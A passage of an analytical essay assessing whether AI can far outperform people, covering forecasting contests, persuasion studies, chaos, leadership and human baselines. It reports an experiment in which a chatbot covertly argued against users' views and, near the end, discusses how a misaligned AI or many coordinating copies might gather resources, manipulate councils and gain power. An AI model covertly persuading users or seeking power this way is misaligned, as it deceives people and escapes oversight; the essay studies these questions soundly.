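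|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the Metaculus contests as evidence that professional forecasters were far ahead of bots. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that most of that lead had disappeared by the spring contest.

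In spring the professionals still beat the bots on 64% of the questions, though the bots tended to win by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season.

The questions were also only partly about geopolitics. Some were about petrol prices or how many cars Tesla would deliver, and the spring questions all had answers within a few months. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no questions, although the samples were small. The contest is good evidence that AI has caught up, or nearly caught up, with professionals on many kinds of short-range questions, but weaker evidence of how well it would forecast a crisis that develops over several years.

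### Why a tie doesn't reveal a limit

So far, the results are consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because no AI system has clearly and meaningfully outperformed the best people. They are also consistent with AI being about to do so. Suppose people have an average Brier score of 0.100 on some set of questions, and an AI system improves each year:

| Year | AI's score if the limit is 0.095 | AI's score if the limit is 0.050 |
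|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

In both cases, the system draws level in year 3. It then has almost nothing left to gain if the limit is 0.095, but still has room to improve if the limit is 0.050. Nobody can observe the limit directly, so the first three years of results wouldn't show which case applied.

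The Metaculus scores are too noisy to show whether the bots are levelling off. The bots gained nearly 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. But the margin of error on the spring score alone was about 3.6 points in either direction, and two of the three earlier changes in the bots' score were declines. With that much noise, the bots could have improved by several points between spring and summer without the scores showing it.

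De Neufville gives a more direct reason to doubt that the bots have reached a limit: they still make avoidable mistakes. They can't open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability. A bot that ties with the best human forecasters despite these problems should improve when its developers fix them, unless the pages it couldn't open contain nothing useful.

### Blending the forecasts

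Researchers can look for room for improvement now by averaging human and machine forecasts and checking whether the average is more accurate than the better of the two. If it is, neither had reached the limit of accuracy.

Suppose a person gives an event a 60% chance and a machine gives it 80%, so that the blend is 70%:

| | Person | Machine | Average of the two scores | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
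| Brier score if it happens | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Whatever happens, the blend scores 0.01 better than the average of the two scores. This is true in general:

blend's score = average of the two scores − ¼ × (difference between the forecasts)²

If a person and a machine have equal Brier scores over many questions but give different forecasts, the average of their forecasts must score better than either does alone. In the long run, a forecaster can match a perfect forecaster's score only by giving the same forecasts. Equal scores with frequent disagreement would therefore be evidence that neither has reached the limit of accuracy.

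When one forecaster is slightly better, the blend beats that forecaster only if the average squared difference between their forecasts is more than twice the gap in their scores. If the gap is 0.005, like the one between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, their forecasts would need to typically differ by more than about 10 percentage points. Nobody can test this on those two because they answered different questions, but Metaculus could test it on its teams, which answered the same questions.

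When a blend of a person's forecast and a machine's beats both, the two may have had different information, and neither need have reasoned badly. Suppose the person knows a minister privately and the machine has read every newspaper in the country. Each might make the best possible use of its information, and the blend could still be more accurate because it draws on both. The result would show that someone with both kinds of information could do better. This matters less when both can search the same public sources.

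An unsuccessful blend of human and machine forecasts would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because people and machines may share mistakes that averaging can't remove. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human and language-model predictions and found that the two tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably eliminate it. They were asking when a person gains from consulting an AI system of unknown accuracy, and such a gain is easier to achieve than beating the better of the two forecasters. Their finding still suggests that blending could improve accuracy only slightly even if both forecasters were well short of the limit.

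Human and AI forecasters can make the same error, and combining their forecasts doesn't remove it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, so averaging their forecasts would also have given 5%.

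### When the answer should be clear

The blogger Scott Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but wrote in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he proposes forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, that level may be special, and the prediction about persuasion may be right too. If AI keeps improving, he would expect it to surpass people in other skills too. He thought there would be a good indication within a year and a decisive answer after two, in mid-2028.

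In November, Alexander judged that AI systems matched or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are often the questions that matter for decisions, and they are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true.

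The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to study a related problem, forecasting cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how that decision affects the chances of each outcome. Nobody can rerun an election this way, so Alexander's two years may be enough for short-range questions with clear outcomes, but not for conditional questions about the real world.

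### Out-arguing champion debaters

Persuasion differs from forecasting because it aims to change the outcome, and there is much clearer evidence that people had room to improve at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

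The human persuaders included ordinary people, the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. After spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, 43 of them returned for a second experiment. The tool showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI system would have written at any point.

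| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's top tenth | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Across the two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

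The AI system had been writing about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers then limited the system to human speed and length, it matched the coached debaters. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from supplying more information in the same conversation.

This result partly supports both sides. It contradicts the idea that speed is irrelevant in most areas, at least for persuasion by text, because speed and volume made a large difference. But the tie at human speed gives no sign that the system was better than the debaters at choosing what to say. Writing speed accounts for the system's entire four-point lead over champion debaters, so it would be a stretch to call it a minor human limitation. The experiments don't show who would win face to face, where a person can use their voice and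 expression and nobody reads 294 words at a time.

### Eight weeks of hints

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built their own chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

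In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

| | Eight weeks of hints | One open conversation |
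|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent change in a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hints failed partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

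Lack of opportunity isn't the whole explanation. If the hints affected only the 60% of people who saw them, the average effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The comparison favours open persuasion somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a smaller test they ran, about social media, two-fifths of the effect had faded three weeks later.

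The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that a system can be extremely persuasive in a debate and have little influence in ordinary use. It didn't include human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether people are near the limit. A person dropping hints into conversations about holiday plans might do even worse than the system did.

### Is giving money away against your interest?

People give up nothing by changing their minds about basic income, so neither the debating experiments nor the chatbot study tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer with an experiment in which AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people by text to give real money to Save the Children. The AI systems were about three times as effective.

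Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what counts as acting against your own interest. Donors act against their financial interest, because they end up with less money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, partly because people often donate voluntarily. A donor who cares about children in poverty may be pleased to have given, in which case the persuader has helped them act on their own values.

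This reply is reasonable, but it could make the prediction impossible to test. If any choice people make willingly counts as in their interest, nobody can ever persuade them to act against their interest. The prediction needs a standard that doesn't treat every loss of money as against a person's interest, but does treat some willing choices that way.

Researchers could contact donors a month later, when the persuader is no longer there, tell them exactly how the persuader had worked, and offer to return the money. Donors who took it back would, by their own judgment, have given against their interest. If AI systems produced more of these regretted donations than trained canvassers did, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If nearly all the extra donors AI persuaded let the charity keep the money, the result would show that AI is better at raising funds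 but wouldn't contradict the prediction.

Trying to persuade people to make larger sacrifices, such as handing over a password or signing a contract on terrible terms, would be a clearer test. Researchers can't ethically let people suffer those losses, but they could use fake passwords or cancel the contracts at the end. The evidence so far shows that people were well short of the limit in text conversations about policy, and probably in raising donations. Nobody has yet run such a test with skilled human persuaders, so we don't know whether people are also well short of the limit at persuading others to act against their own interests.

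## Does capability require an accurate model?

The AI system that out-persuaded champion debaters did so mainly by writing more and faster, with little sign that it understood its audience better than the debaters did. This is some evidence against the argument's third premise, that what a system can achieve depends on the accuracy of its world model. But there are serious arguments for the premise, mostly about tasks in which nobody can predict far ahead.

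### Tasks with low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson describe two reasons why a task might leave little room to outperform people. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, in which most children learn to force a draw. Or it may be so hard that no intelligence could do it well, like planning a pinball shot that will bounce a dozen times. Chess falls between the two, and computers have been better than the best human player since 1997.

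A planner compares options by their likely results. If chaos makes the results of two shots equally uncertain, even the cleverest planner has no reason to prefer either and does no better than a coin toss. Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) considers how chaos could limit manipulation. A superintelligence might simulate someone's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. But where brain activity is chaotic, even a near-perfect copy would stop matching the person within about a second. The system would then have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as a good salesperson does. Heninger and Johnson think the upper limit on persuasion may therefore be fairly low, though they had not checked how far people can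 already brainwash one another.

### Running a company

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related argument about leadership. They imagine two competing companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI systems.

Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can fully test a ten-year strategy without following it for ten years. Barak and Edelman argue that the further ahead people look, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a simple rule of thumb, until it is no better. They therefore expect AI engineers to be far better than unaided human ones, but an AI chief executive to be at most slightly better than a person with AI advisers.

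Barak and Edelman also think that systems will struggle to learn long tasks by trial and error. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system gets a reward only if it finishes. It will finish 37% of tasks that take 100 actions, but only about one in 23,000 tasks that take 1,000, so it will hardly ever have a success to learn from. Readers who discussed the essay online questioned how much this matters. They argued that most long tasks offer useful early feedback to anyone who knows what to look for, such as a new shop's first month of sales. They also noted that language models had learned a good deal about how events unfold over years, although their training rewarded them only for predicting the next word.

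### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. They took the averages from Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, a study of politicians that used data on Sweden's entire population:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
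| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman regard the politicians and chief executives as the long-range decision-makers. These people scored lower than the doctors, although the heads of the largest companies earned three times as much. If intelligence were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

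The same table contains evidence against them, because chief executives' scores rise with company size. A modest average also doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant. As AI Impacts points out, the data would look the same if leaders had to trade intelligence off against other useful qualities, such as charisma.

Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on nine independent traits, including intelligence. If companies choose people whose combined score is 3 standard deviations above average, those people will average only 3 ÷ √9 = 1 standard deviation above the mean on each trait. Yet if two candidates were equal on the other eight traits, the more intelligent one would always be the better choice.

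Companies seem to look for things that tests miss. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* reports that a top manager at a large company often has more than a hundred subordinates who score higher on qualities people associate with managers.

One reader called the Swedish comparison the essay's weakest point, and Edelman agreed that it might be. Edelman added that even if smarter chief executives do better, AI advisers might fully make up for what a human chief executive lacks.

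Differences between people are also weak evidence about a machine with very different abilities. Another reader estimated that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos could read about 1,000 pages of company reports in a day. An AI system might take in some 30 million times as much, including details that summaries leave out. One of the authors doubted that processing more information would help much in a job like the US presidency. AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect a smaller advantage for AI, but not one close to zero. That seems right, since a chief executive makes many decisions that show results within weeks.

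### Steering what nobody can predict

Skilled pinball players don't need to predict the ball's path far ahead because they keep it out of the chaotic parts of the table. A reader commenting on Heninger's 2023 essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that demand genius when they can be avoided.

Frequent correction can also replace long-range prediction. Suppose a ball's distance from its intended path grows fivefold every second. A controller measures the ball's position to the nearest millimetre and pushes it back once a second. Each push returns the ball to within 1 mm of the path, and the ball stays within 5 mm of the path until the next push. The controller can keep doing this for hours. Without the pushes, an error of 1 mm would grow to more than 15 metres in six seconds.

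The controller needs to model only the next second, but it must do so accurately. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' proof that capable agents must have information about what each action leads to next. An agent can have that information and still be unable to predict where the ball would end up if left alone. So the third premise is plausible for short-range accuracy, but an agent that can keep correcting its course may need very little long-range accuracy.

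Chaos can even help a controller, because small pushes have large effects. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable" for this reason. Others replied that the controller has to keep steering, since a chaotic system soon drifts off course if the controller loses contact with it. Someone else who is also making corrections can cancel the first controller's pushes with much less intelligence than it took to plan them.

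People also change their surroundings so that they have less to predict. Rails keep trains from drifting off course, and a family with a heated house can stay comfortable in January without a good forecast. AI Impacts accepts that people can sometimes engineer chaos away or make it irrelevant, and that some systems will remain unpredictable whatever anyone does.

An error can be corrected only if someone discovers it while there is still time to act. A government that buries nuclear waste in the wrong rock may not find out for centuries. The effects of a new way of teaching children to read may take ten years to appear, by which time the first pupils have left school. Barak and Edelman's argument is much stronger for decisions like these than for the daily running of a company.

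### More attempts and better odds

A system can also achieve more than people while being no more accurate than they are. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers imagined an AI system that imitates ten trillion clever, conscientious people, each working at 100 times human speed. Such a system would be far more capable than people without being omniscient.

Suppose each idea for a new battery has a 1% chance of working, whether it comes from a chemist or an AI system. A chemist with time to test ten ideas has about a 10% chance of finding a battery that works. Three hundred copies of the system, each testing one idea, have a 95% chance. This assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently and that the copies have enough laboratories.

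Lower cost has a similar effect. If an analysis costs £1 instead of £1,000, a company can afford one for decisions it used to make by guesswork. Breadth helps too, because a system that reads every department's records can detect that two departments are about to buy the same software. None of this requires a better forecast than a person could make.

Where a system is more accurate, a tiny advantage can accumulate. Suppose an investor makes bets that pay as much as they cost, and has a 52% chance of winning each one:

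| Number of independent bets | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

This advantage would be hard to detect in a forecasting contest. Someone who knows that the chance is 52% has an expected Brier score of 0.2496, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. It would take about 10,000 questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error. People could therefore be very close to the limit of accuracy and still lose heavily, over many decisions, to a system that was slightly closer.

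The calculation fails if the bets are correlated. Suppose the 1,000 bets come in ten groups of 100, and all the bets in a group win or lose together, as bets on house prices might when interest rates change. The investor then effectively has only ten independent bets, and comes out ahead 43% of the time and breaks even 24% of the time.

Opportunities to use a small advantage can also be rare or disappear. A political party may fight one general election every four or five years, so a 52% chance of winning each one would take a long time to produce noticeably better results than an even chance. In markets, traders look for patterns and respond to them, which can make the patterns disappear.

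A single disaster can also wipe out all the gains. Suppose each bet carries a separate one-in-1,000 risk of bankruptcy. The investor has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 bets, and a 33% chance of surviving them and finishing ahead. Someone with no advantage and no risk of bankruptcy would finish ahead 49% of the time. Small advantages should therefore matter more in setting supermarket prices, which involves thousands of similar decisions, than in deciding whether to go to war.

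### Choosing the human baseline

The conclusion that AI cannot exceed people by much also depends on which people it is compared with and what help they have. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI. They think the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute human power to knowledge and technology, since modern humans are biologically similar to ancestors who could not have altered the planet's climate. A better AI system would therefore make the people who use it more powerful too.

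*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, answers with a parody borrowed from a 2017 paper. A person standing on a train is, in a sense, larger than either one alone, but nobody would conclude that trains are no bigger than people.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person working with a chess program can now hardly do better than follow its advice. But according to Barak and Edelman, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They knew of no major tournament for such teams since a large jump in the programs' strength, presumably because the people would have been unnecessary.

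An invented example shows what can happen to the comparison as the human contribution shrinks. Each figure is the number of problems solved out of 100:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI alone | 40 | 75 | 95 |
| Person using AI | 65 | 82 | 95 |
| Added by the person | 25 | 7 | 0 |

The AI system never outperforms the person who uses it, because someone who knows when to defer can always copy its answers. "AI cannot outperform people who use AI" would therefore be true even if people contributed nothing, so we can learn little from it about how close unaided people are to the limit.

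The comparison is more useful for asking whether organisations that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't, as long as it includes the disadvantages of doing so. If a manager takes an hour to approve what the system decides in a second, the company may lose business even though its decisions are just as good.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay asked how easily a human with an AI adviser might turn into "AI with a human peripheral". One of them replied that people choose leaders mainly for sharing their interests, so an AI system would have to be much better than a human candidate to win their trust. This is a good argument about presidents and chief executives, whom voters and company boards choose, but it is less convincing for decisions such as a shop's prices, because few people ask who set them.

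The human baseline also changes over time. The AI Futures Project argues that someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. The group agrees that some error is irreducible and that people may be closer to the limit in forecasting than in many other fields, but it sees no reason why the limit should be at the level of today's best forecasters.

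### Influence without correctness

All these comparisons assume that people can tell who did better. Suppose an AI system advises town councils. It might help them repair roads much faster, and anyone could check that. But some residents want lower taxes and others want more buses, and there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If so, the question of whether AI can govern much better than people overall has no clear meaning.

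The system's influence is easier to measure. Researchers could count how often the councils follow its advice and how much money they move because of it. To gain this influence, the system has to predict which proposals councillors will accept and how residents will vote. Those questions have clear answers even if "what is good for the town?" doesn't, so a limit on how accurate the system can be about good government does not limit its power over the towns.

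Some evidence suggests that a system can influence people without being shown to be accurate. People rated a language model's moral advice above an ethicist's, though they had no way to check which was right, and advice changed what people thought they should do. A trusted forecaster can also cause a bank run by predicting one.

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulation, and give the example of how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone. A reader replied that a person is much better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. The exchange doesn't settle how well an AI system could manipulate people, but an adviser that understood what each councillor wanted would have an advantage over one that merely argued well.

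Gaining power may not require much foresight either. Another reader described a system with harmful long-term aims that can't predict which plan will achieve them. It could still collect money and other resources useful for almost any plan, much as a student who hasn't chosen a career can save money. The reader thought this might require less foresight than a person has.

One author asked why such a system would be more likely to succeed than an ambitious person with AI assistants. In their view, it would be one more power-seeker among many, and the threats and alliances that restrain people could restrain it too, as long as it was not much more capable than its rivals. This argument is reasonable for one system with roughly human abilities. It is less reassuring for thousands of copies that share the same aims, because they could work together without having to recruit each other, while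 an ambitious person needs allies who may refuse or change sides.
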